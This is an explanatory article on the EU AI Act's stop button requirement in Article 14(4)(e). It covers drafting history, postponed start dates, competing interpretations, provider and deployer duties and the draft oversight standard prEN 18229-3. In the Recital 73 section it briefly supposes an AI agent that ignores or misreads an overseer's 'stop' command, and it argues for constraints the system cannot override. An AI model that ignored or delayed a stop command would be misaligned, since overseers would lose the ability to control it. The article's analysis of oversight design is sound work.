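# The stop button requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

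## What is the stop button requirement, and when does it take effect?

The stop button requirement is Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which treats artificial intelligence largely as a matter of product safety. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers must provide these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them intervene in their operation or interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

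An example from surgery shows why those last few words matter. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of high-risk AI. Suppose such a system is steering an instrument, and the surgeon sees the tip drifting towards an artery and presses stop. The arm should stop moving, but if it goes slack, or locks while clamped on tissue, stopping could do more harm than the drift would have done. A button that only cuts the power would therefore probably not be enough. The requirement does not bind anyone yet, and will not before December 2027.

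### High-risk systems and who is responsible for them

The Act regulates AI according to risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, leaves most AI systems largely unregulated, and applies most of its obligations to high-risk systems. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

One route runs through products. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the law on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is itself a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. The surgical system comes in this way. (Annex I also has a Section B, for aviation and, since July 2026, machinery, where Article 14 does not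 apply directly.)

A system can also be classed as high-risk because of its use. The uses listed in Annex III include sorting CVs, scoring exams, rating people's credit, identifying people remotely by their faces, and serving as a safety component in critical infrastructure, though it is difficult to say how much of a power or water network that last entry covers. Even for a listed use, Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirm that such a provider must still document its reasoning before sale and register the system, and that national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

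The Act splits responsibility between two organisations, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the AI system, or has somebody develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the operating theatre, the provider is the firm that supplies the AI and the deployer is the hospital. The surgeon is the overseer, the natural person to whom the deployer has assigned human oversight. Article 14(4)(e) concerns what the overseer can do, but it places the duty on the provider, whose staff have probably never met the overseer and will not be in the room.

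Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider draws up technical documentation, which must include an assessment of the human oversight measures needed under Article 14. It then puts the system through a conformity assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. For a product under Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can need assessment by an outside body. Providers of the others assess their own systems, so a company that sells exam-scoring software decides for itself whether its stop function satisfies Article 14, though an authority may review the paperwork later.

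Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, are supposed to make it clearer how to comply. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, authorities must assume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains this rule, known as the presumption of conformity. The Act contains little engineering detail, so most providers' engineers will work from the standard.

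Using a harmonised standard is voluntary. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a compromise draft from the negotiations, the Council's Presidency deleted a sentence that would have tied logging functions to recognised standards, explaining that standards "are not obligatory". A provider that doesn't use a harmonised standard must describe in detail how it met the requirements by other means. Certain product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards for the product. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications (a substitute that the Commission can adopt itself), covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Otherwise, it must pay for an outside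 assessment.

### The stop function as the last of five abilities

Article 14 has five paragraphs, and the stop function comes at the very end of the fourth.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This includes in particular risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity.

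Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a staffing rule, or do both.

Paragraph 4 then turns to the overseers. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

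- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state.

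The last two abilities are easy to confuse, but (d) is mostly about an output and (e) is about a running system. A recruiter who distrusts an AI ranking of job applicants can ignore it, and hardly needs a stop button. When software is moving a scalpel, the action happens before anyone can disregard the output, so oversight depends mostly on (e). Ability (e) also depends on the earlier abilities in the list, since a person who has missed the fault, or who trusts the machine over their own eyes, will not press the button.

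Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### How "a safe state" got into the clause

The Commission's April 2021 proposal already required that overseers be able to intervene or to interrupt the system through a stop button "or a similar procedure", but it did not require the system to stop in a safe state. Under a literal reading, being able to unplug the system would have been enough.

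The member states, negotiating in the Council, changed the wording around the stop button clause. The Commission's text had required oversight measures that enable people to do the five things "as appropriate to the circumstances". In January 2022 the French Presidency rewrote this opening of paragraph 4 to require that the system reach the user in such a way that people can do them, and added "and proportionate". The Council of the EU explained that the changes clarified that the technical requirements fall on the provider and ensured that those requirements are "not too excessive, depending on the circumstances". Both changes are still in the law. The stop button clause itself was unchanged in the common position of the Council of the EU (2022), which ministers adopted that December. By then the Council had also softened ability (a) by removing the word "fully" from the requirement that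 people be able to understand the system.

In Amendment 319, part of the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, Parliament added the requirement that the system can "come to a halt in a safe state". The same amendment made an exception where "the human interference increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance", judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, prints Parliament's position beside the Commission's original.

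The first half of that exception makes some sense, because human intervention can make things worse in some processes, and a legislator might well not want to require a button for them. But a provider could have used the second half to avoid the requirement almost anywhere, because stopping a system nearly always hurts its performance, if performance means doing the job it was doing.

The 2024 text keeps "a halt in a safe state" but drops the exception that followed. Parliament and the Council seem to have removed the exception during their negotiations, well before the final edits. A note by the Council of the EU (2023), written ahead of the negotiating session of 6 December 2023, lists Article 14 among the provisionally agreed articles. An undated intermediate draft, copied on the software company Algolia's website as *Article 14*, includes the safe state without the exception, but its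 paragraph 4 still refers to the "user" where the final law has "deployer".

The Act does not explain why the legislators deleted the exception. They may have decided that if an abrupt stop is dangerous, the provider should design a better one rather than leave it out. Or they may have thought the exception superfluous, because "as appropriate and proportionate" already lets a provider argue that a stop function makes no sense for a particular system. The drafting history is consistent with both explanations. Either way, a provider can no longer cite lost performance as a ground that the law itself recognises for having no stop function.

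### When the requirement starts to apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Under the original timetable, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page, the requirements for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 to systems classified as high-risk under EU product law.

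Both dates were later postponed. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published a package of changes to EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only once standards or other support tools were available to providers. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty. Their May 2026 compromise replaced the floating start with fixed delays, according to A&O Shearman's client briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline for Annex III systems.

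The requirement now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. That is a delay of sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve months for AI in Annex I products.

In the recitals, the European Union's legislators attribute the postponement to delays in standards, guidance and setting up national authorities, and argue that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. The complaint about standards is fair, since CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by late October 2026 had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development, according to the European Parliament briefing. None of these reasons concerns the merits of human oversight. The new dates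 are fixed, so if the standard on human oversight is late again, providers of Annex III systems will still have to give their deployers a stop function from 2 December 2027, and will have to work out for themselves how to design a good one.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. It amends Articles 10 and 11 but nothing between them and Article 17, and the European Commission's consolidated text shows no amendment to Article 14. However, a new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit particular requirements for products whose own sectoral law already protects people at least as well. Those requirements could include Article 14.

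Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals extend this exemption to whole product lines. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A provider that releases a system in November 2027 could therefore still be selling it years later without the stop function that a competitor's newer system must have. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. For other older systems, much will depend on which software updates count as a significant change.

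## What must a provider build, and what must a deployer do?

Article 14(4)(e) requires a provider to make stopping possible but does not require anyone to stop the system. Any duty to stop comes from other rules, mostly Article 26, and falls on the deployer. The text is fairly clear about that division, but much less clear about whether every high-risk system needs a stop function, because the clause has several qualifications and an "or" that a provider could read as offering a choice.

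Lawyers who interpret EU law start with the ordinary meaning of the words, then look at the surrounding provisions and the purpose of the rule. They also consider proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have some practical effect. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out this method for the code of practice on general-purpose AI models, but the method also works for Article 14.

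### What the words require

The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled" to do the things on the list. A provider could fail this test even with a stop button, for example if the button appears only on an administrator's screen or if its function isn't explained in the manual. But if an overseer could have stopped the system and chose not to, the provider has still met the requirement.

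The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities. It can be read as governing how a provider builds a stop function (one click or two, a button per machine or one for the whole site) or whether the provider must build one at all. The test in paragraph 3 is the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider's costs are not listed, but they would probably still count for something, since proportionality in EU law generally weighs burdens against aims. A provider whose only argument is expense is nevertheless in a weak position.

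Under Article 14, overseers must be able to "intervene in the operation" of the system or "interrupt" it, but the "or" leaves unclear who chooses between the two. If the provider chooses, it could offer only some means of intervening, such as a setting that changes how many loan applications the software flags, and no way to stop the system. If the overseer chooses, the provider must offer both. Ordinary usage allows either reading. A hotel required to let guests "change or cancel a booking" could hardly refuse all cancellations, yet a hotel required to let guests "pay by card or bank transfer" would probably comply with only a card machine. The difference seems to be whether the two options meet the same need. Adjusting a system that works badly and halting one that is doing harm look like different needs, which favours leaving the choice to the overseer.

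"A similar procedure" means that the provider does not have to supply a literal button. A software command, a key switch or a shutdown sequence could all qualify, provided that the system can come to a halt in a safe state. What counts as a safe state for a physical process is a hard engineering question. Overseers must presumably also be able to carry out the procedure themselves, and fairly quickly, although the Act sets no time limit. Having to email the provider's helpdesk and wait for a reply would not be enough.

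The words "when technically feasible" in paragraph 3(a) apply only to measures that the provider builds into the system, so they do not remove the need for oversight. If building a measure in is not feasible, the provider can still identify one for the deployer to carry out under paragraph 3(b), such as a procedure for cutting the connection through which the system sends its commands.

Read alone, paragraph 3 lets the provider choose between built-in measures and measures for the deployer, since it accepts "either one or both". The risk management rules are stricter. Under the European Commission's *Article 9* text, a provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and use other controls for risks it cannot eliminate. A provider that could easily have built a stop function, but instead told the deployer in the manual to unplug the server, would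 have to justify that choice.

### Does every high-risk system need a stop function?

On a strict reading of Article 14, every high-risk system needs a stop button, and the phrase "appropriate and proportionate" affects only what kind it needs. VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, comes closest to this view. Its *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) describes oversight as a mandatory risk control for all high-risk systems and lists intervention among the things oversight "must ensure", without adding "appropriate and proportionate". But VDE gives the stop button only as an example of intervention, and it accepts that the level of oversight depends on risk, autonomy and context. VDE was writing a checklist for engineers and may not have meant to take a position on the legal question.

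The proportionate reading, which has more explicit support, lets some systems do without a stop function because their overseers can intervene in another way or refuse the output. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann argues that providers should adjust their controls, including human oversight, to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. He borrows a test from safety regulation under which a manufacturer keeps reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. His framework covers controls in general, but it would presumably let a provider omit a stop function that added almost no safety. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, reports that Johannes Walter of the ZEW economic research institute describes oversight at its most basic as the ability to intervene or to overrule an algorithm's decision.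 In its summary of Article 14, the European Commission calls for proportional measures and says that people must be able to "override" the system. The summary does not mention a stop, though the Commission warns that its summaries have no legal force.

The text favours the proportionate reading. The qualification comes before all five abilities, and the legislators could have left it out, as they did in paragraph 5. That paragraph requires two people to confirm a biometric match, with specific exceptions but no general "as appropriate". The drafting history doesn't help much, because Parliament's deleted exception is consistent with either reading.

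Both sides can cite Recital 73. It describes as "essential" the mechanisms that help a person decide whether to intervene, or to stop a system that "does not perform as intended", but qualifies this with "as appropriate". Recitals guide interpretation but create no obligations, so a provider could not lose a case on this sentence alone.

The purpose of oversight does more to narrow the proportionate reading. Article 14(2) makes reducing risk the aim of oversight, so it makes sense to ask what harm a stop would prevent that the other abilities would not. A stop function would add very little to software that scores an essay only when a teacher clicks on it, because the software does nothing between clicks and the teacher can ignore a score she distrusts. If the same software marked 3,000 essays overnight and published the grades at seven in the morning, a teacher who noticed a fault at midnight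 would need to stop the run, since she could not sensibly reject 3,000 scores one at a time.

The better dividing line is probably between systems that wait for a person and systems that carry on without one, whether or not they move machinery. The principle of *effet utile* also supports this. If a provider could always answer point (e) by saying that overseers are free to disregard the output, (e) would add nothing to point (d), which already gives them that freedom.

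The proportionate reading is therefore probably correct, but it excuses fewer systems than a provider might hope. It also saves the provider little where it clearly applies, because a setting that disables a piece of office software costs almost nothing to build, and a cautious provider will build it to avoid the argument. The choice of reading matters more where a safe stop is expensive or technically difficult. Many of those systems control something physical, and the purpose of Article 14 most strongly supports requiring a stop in such systems.

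Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes about interpretation of the Act in general. The Court will usually need a national court to refer a question from a real dispute, and a dispute about Article 14 can hardly arise before the requirement applies in December 2027. Providers will therefore have to design their first compliant systems without a ruling.

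### Has the Commission explained Article 14?

The European Commission has apparently not yet issued guidance on how to meet the stop button requirement. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (19 May 2026) cover an earlier step, deciding whether a system is high-risk. Their disclaimer limits them to classification under Article 6, and datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, confirms that they do not deal with how to meet the requirements.

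The draft does mention human oversight, mainly to establish that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer. According to summaries by two law firms, the draft describes oversight under Article 14 as essential for all high-risk systems (Addleshaw Goddard) and as a prerequisite for compliance (Arthur Cox). This is weak support for the strict reading, because every high-risk system can need human oversight without every one needing each of the five abilities to the same degree.

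When the draft appeared, Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission would supplement it with guidelines on the obligations for high-risk systems. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published these, even in draft. Recital 37 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also calls for guidelines on AI in Annex I products by 1 August 2027. These will mainly cover how manufacturers can combine the Act's procedures with those of existing product law, and the recital singles out Articles 8, 9 and 17 rather than Article 14.

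### A stop that the system cannot override

A stop function is of little use to an overseer if the AI can ignore it. Recital 73 addresses this explicitly, though Article 14 does not. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system responds to its human operator and has built-in limits that it cannot override.

Suppose an AI agent is working through a backlog of benefit claims, and the overseer types "stop" into a chat window. If the word reaches the model as one more instruction, the model may finish the current batch first or mistake the word for part of a claimant's letter. If the overseer instead presses a button that makes a separate program withdraw the agent's access to the claims database, the agent cannot change another claim, however the model interprets its instructions. The recital describes this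 second design.

The provider needs to build both responsiveness and a constraint into a stop function, because the command has to arrive promptly and the system must be unable to cancel it. A system can have one of these properties without the other. For example, an agent that cannot spend more than €500 has a constraint, but it responds poorly if it takes ten minutes to react to its overseer. Another agent might obey at once only because its model has learned to obey, in which case it has no constraint.

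The Act defines "operator" to cover organisations such as providers, deployers, importers and distributors. That definition is a slightly odd fit for the recital's phrase "human operator", which must mean the person operating the system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* page nevertheless inserts the definition beside the phrase.

VDE says providers "must" build in constraints that the system cannot override. This is stronger than the recital, which uses "should" and "where appropriate". But for the stop function, Article 14 itself probably supports VDE's conclusion, because an overseer cannot interrupt a system that is able to ignore a request to stop.

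### Who has to do what

The provider starts with risk management under Article 9. It must identify and evaluate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, then adopt measures until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify who makes this judgment. In practice the provider will, at least until an authority asks to review its documentation. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information.

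Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The tests must ensure that the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The provider should therefore be able to show that the stop button works, for instance by reporting how often the system halted within the intended time and what state it was in afterwards. The provider must also consider the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, so a shutdown procedure that only a software engineer could follow would be unsuitable for a primary school.

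The provider must also tell the deployer what it has built. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires instructions for use that describe the human oversight measures and the foreseeable circumstances in which the system may create risks. These instructions matter because the deployer's duties refer to them.

The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires a deployer to use the system according to the instructions and monitor its operation. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a stop function, authority may matter most, because an overseer who needs a director's permission to press the button doesn't really have the authority to stop the system. The deployer may organise its own staff and resources, so the Act sets no ratio of overseers to systems and does not require anyone to watch a screen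 continuously, unless the provider's instructions call for it.

Article 26(5) contains the clearest duty to stop. If a deployer has reason to consider that a system, even when used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in the sense of Article 79(1), it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and must suspend use of the system.

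Suspending use is different from pressing stop. An overseer might halt a system, check a sensor and restart it two minutes later, with no legal consequences. Suspension is the organisation's decision and could last for months. A deployer can suspend even a system with no stop function, by ceasing to use it. Because the duty to suspend use falls on the deployer, an overseer who hesitates does not personally breach Article 26, though they may breach an employment contract or a professional rule.

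Police have a more specific duty when they use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect. If the court or authority refuses permission, they must stop that use "with immediate effect" and delete the personal data linked to it. This duty also falls on the deployer, not the company that sold the software.

Providers and deployers face the same maximum fine. Under *Article 99*, it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The punishable breaches include those of Article 16, which obliges providers to make sure that their high-risk systems meet the requirements, including Article 14, and those of Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. Article 14 itself is not listed. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* page, member states must take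 into account the interests and economic viability of smaller firms, which since the 2026 amendments include "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category.

The provider and deployer may also answer to different authorities. National authorities supervise most systems. But when the same corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider, with exceptions, according to recital 31 of the Omnibus. National authorities still supervise an outside customer that deploys the system.

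### A recruitment tool, from design file to halt

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and emails rejections to the lowest-ranked every evening. A city council uses it to hire bus drivers and receives 900 applications. The tool is high-risk, and would be even if a manager approved every final hire. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains this with a very similar example.

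The company's engineers note in the design file that the tool may rank people lower because their driving licences come from abroad, which could amount to discrimination. They retrain the model and remove most of the effect. The evening emails make the remaining risk worse, because a single fault could lead to hundreds of rejections before anybody looks. Deleting the email feature would be the safest fix and is technically feasible, so an authority might ask why the company didn't do it. The company answers that customers need the feature and that it has added a button marked "pause screening" to control the risk.

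When an overseer presses the button, the mail server refuses all further messages from the tool, and every unprocessed application stays where it is. The server enforces the pause, so it does not depend on the ranking model. The company decides in advance that no email may leave more than ten seconds after the press, tests this limit in 500 trials under heavy load, and files the results. In the manual, it explains how to pause and restart the tool, which warning signs to look for, and that pausing does not recall emails already sent.

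Before it switches the tool on, the council, as a public authority, must check that the system is in the EU database, and may not use it otherwise. It must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, a duty that applies to certain deployers from 2 December 2027. The European Commission has published a draft form for this assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to its notice *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The council tells applicants that it is using the tool. It then appoints a recruiter as overseer, trains her, and puts in writing that she may pause screening without asking anyone.

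On the second afternoon she looks at the shortlist of 60. About one applicant in five has a foreign licence, so she expects roughly a dozen on the list, but there are none. She presses the button, and that evening's rejections stay in the queue. The button can't recall the 200 rejections sent the night before. To correct those, the council has to find the applicants in the logs, which it must keep for at least six months, and reopen their applications.

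Article 14 did not oblige her to press the button. The next morning, the council reviews the shortlist and concludes that the tool may be discriminating even when staff use it as instructed. Article 26(5) then requires the council to inform the company and the authority and to suspend its use of the tool.

If the button had failed, the company would probably have been in breach. If it had worked but the recruiter had needed permission from a head of personnel who was on holiday, the council would have been at fault. If the tool had never sent emails and had ranked applicants only when the recruiter asked, the company might lawfully have left the button out, because she could have closed the window and read the applications herself.

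## How do the draft European standards interpret the clause?

The company in the recruitment example had to choose its own ten-second limit because Article 14 does not set one. Harmonised standards are supposed to help with such decisions. CEN and CENELEC have drafted one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3 ("pr" marks a draft and "EN" a European standard). Judging by its structure, the draft treats a stop as a transition to a safe state, and as one of several oversight functions that a provider selects and designs through risk management. The draft also has a clause for cases where no human can intervene in real time. It has no legal effect yet and probably won't be finished before 2027.

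### From one framework to a separate standard

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The European Files, a policy magazine, lists ten subjects in that request, including human oversight, risk management and cybersecurity. The Commission replaced the request in 2025 with one based on the final text of the Act. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for the work.

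In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail, the scope of each standard and how the standards fitted together, the European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The committee then missed both of that year's deadlines.

That autumn CEN and CENELEC took steps to speed up the work. On 30 September their Technical Board postponed new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In October the two bodies created a small drafting group for six delayed drafts and set the fourth quarter of 2026 as the delivery target. They also decided that a standard could skip its final vote if it had a positive outcome at the public enquiry, when national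 standards bodies collect comments and vote (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

Skipping the final vote saves time, but CEN and CENELEC plan to address enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. If a hospital engineer pointed out a flaw in the stop clause in September 2026, the first published version might still contain it. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary, and working groups can comment on each draft before the enquiry begins. The committee's calendar also has time-limited phases for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), so some corrections may come sooner.

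Meanwhile, human oversight moved from one document to another. The committee originally planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework", and a working draft went to national experts on 12 November 2024, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). The committee then split the framework in two. A listing by Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2025), put logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1, and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. In March 2026 the institute registered a Part 3 called "Transparency and human oversight", according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Part 1 now covers only logging, and when the German standards institute, DIN, opened its own project for Part 3 on 29 May, the title no longer mentioned transparency.

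The split may have been a response to the Commission's complaints about structure and scope, or a way to let the logging standard go ahead before the rest. It also left some older advice out of date. Guidance from the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA (2025) and from VDE refers readers to Part 1 for human oversight, but Part 1 is now a draft about logging.

DIN published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments in Germany until 7 October. As of early December, CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have announced the result of the enquiry.

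The quality management standard's timeline suggests how long the next stage could take. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. By June, the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) no longer had the "pr" that marks a draft. At the same pace, Part 3 would come out around March 2027, a few months after the target and about nine months before the requirement applies to Annex III systems. The Commission would then have to assess the standard and publish its reference in the Official Journal.

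### What the draft's structure suggests

DIN sells the full draft from €105.20, but anyone can read its table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The headings show which questions the drafters expect a provider to answer, and roughly in what order, but not what counts as a good answer.

Suppose a company sells software that classifies emergency calls and sends out ambulances, a use listed in Annex III. The draft's main chapter begins with risk management, so the company would first identify risk scenarios (clause 5.2.1), such as the software sending ambulances to the wrong street because a phone network reports old locations. It would then consider the "reaction timeframe" (5.2.2), presumably the time an overseer has to act before harm occurs. For a patient in cardiac arrest, that is a few minutes at most. After these steps, the company would select and document its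 oversight measures (5.2.3).

The draft is unlikely to set a single time limit. Its scope, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is not specific to any sector, and a limit that suited ambulances would make little sense for exam grading. The draft more likely requires each provider to work out and justify its own timeframe. The company in the recruitment example could then still choose ten seconds, but it would have to show how that figure followed from the risk. Providers would therefore need to analyse the risk before designing the button.

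Clause 5.2.4 is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which suggests that for some systems, no person will be able to step in while the system is acting.

With an implanted defibrillator, for example, it is feasible to stop the system but not to intervene in a particular shock. The device detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds, perhaps while both the patient and the cardiologist are asleep. If the manufacturer used AI to recognise the rhythm, nobody could review each shock beforehand, and an implant that needed approval for each shock would be useless. But a doctor can still suspend the shocks in advance, which with many existing implants only requires holding a magnet over the patient's chest.

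How well clause 5.2.4 fits Article 14 depends on whether it respects that difference. It fits well if it deals only with real-time interventions and requires providers to compensate with automatic limits or a way to switch the system off beforehand. If it lets a provider record that intervention is infeasible and leave out the stop function altogether, it is much harder to reconcile with the Act, because infeasibility there excuses only built-in measures. The clause's heading is compatible with either version, but the first seems more likely because the Commission has to check the standard against the Act before citing it.

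The next clause, "Overload and conflict" (5.2.5), probably concerns overseers who receive more alerts than they can handle, or whose instructions contradict each other. A standard can only require the provider to plan for these conditions, and experiments are needed to find out how well people cope with them.

The draft then divides oversight measures into three categories. In the ambulance service, continuous monitoring (5.3.4) might mean a dispatcher watching every assignment as the software makes it. With an alert-triggered measure (5.3.3), the software would assign ambulances automatically but alert a supervisor before sending one more than, say, 20 kilometres. Retrospective review (5.3.2) might mean a manager checking the previous week's assignments.

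A manager reviewing last week's calls can suspend the software or have it corrected, but can't redirect an ambulance that already went to the wrong street. A provider that chose retrospective review alone would therefore be relying on the harm being slow or reversible. That assumption is plausible for some exam scores but not for emergency calls. Because the categories come under a risk process, the draft seems to fit the proportionate reading of Article 14 better than the strict one. The evidence is weak, though, because the draft puts the stop function in a separate clause that might apply whatever category the provider chooses.

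Clause 5.7 covers the functions that let a "designated person", the draft's term for what is probably the overseer, intervene. Its subclauses follow the Act closely:

| Article 14(4) | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| (d) disregard the output | 5.7.2 Disregard |
| (d) override the output | 5.7.3 Override |
| (d) reverse the output | 5.7.4 Reverse |
| (e) intervene, or interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | 5.7.5 Safe state transition |

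None of the headings contains the word "stop" or "button". The word "transition" suggests that the provider must design the whole path from normal operation to the safe state, including whatever must keep working during the change. In the ambulance service, the software might stop taking new calls and pass the queue to human dispatchers, while crews already on the road carry on. A button that only cut the power, leaving callers with a dead line, would provide little of this transition.

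The draft's structure also bears on whether a provider may offer another way to intervene instead of a stop. The draft covers the safe state in its own clause (5.7.5), separate from the override function, so a provider that offered only an override would have nothing to enter under that clause. This supports the view that overseers need both a stop and an override, unless the general clause (5.7.1) lets the provider choose among the functions.

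Engineers can expect little detail on the safe state. Clause 5.7.5 begins on page 23 and the next clause on page 24, so the draft covers it in about a page at most. This brevity is probably unavoidable in a standard meant for both exam software and surgical robots. A manufacturer who needs to know how a moving arm should stop will have to look in the older standards for stopping machines.

Two other headings suggest that the drafters want to limit how much a provider can leave to deployers. Clause 5.4.1 sets conditions for measures that the deployer carries out, and 5.4.2 covers "Limitations on residual risk". A provider that left a serious danger in its product and told the deployer to watch for it might fail to meet these clauses, as it might fail to meet Article 9. The draft also includes testing for automation bias (5.5.2), whereas Article 14 requires only that overseers be enabled to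 remain aware of it.

### Which documents could give a presumption of conformity

At least four documents are relevant to the stop function, but only the two European drafts are on course to give a presumption of conformity.

| Document | Subject | Last known stage | Could it give a presumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, public enquiry in 2026 | Yes, for Article 14, once finished and cited |
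| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent to enquiry in May 2026 | Yes, for Article 9, once finished and cited |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft, enquiry in early 2026 | Not as it stands |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Published in 2024 | Not as it stands |

Much of the technical groundwork for AI standards comes from the international bodies ISO and IEC. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that CEN and CENELEC build on this work and add an annex linking the clauses of the European standard to articles of the Act. In prEN 18229-3, this is Annex ZA, which shows how far the presumption of conformity would reach.

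An international document could in principle become a European one, but the Commission has been strict about this. It concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, could not satisfy the Act's rules on quality management, partly because the standard and the Act have fundamentally different concepts of risk.

ISO/IEC 42105 would face a further obstacle because it consists of guidance. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as a draft, with comments open until 16 February 2026. Guidance generally makes recommendations, but under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should set requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices and include reproducible tests. An authority can't easily test whether a system complies with a recommendation, though a provider can still learn a good deal from it.

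ISO/IEC TS 8200 deals more directly with the engineering of a stop function. It covers whether people can observe a system's state, how the system moves between states, and how control passes between the machine and a person, all of which are useful to understand before designing a safe state transition. But it is an international technical specification, and following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

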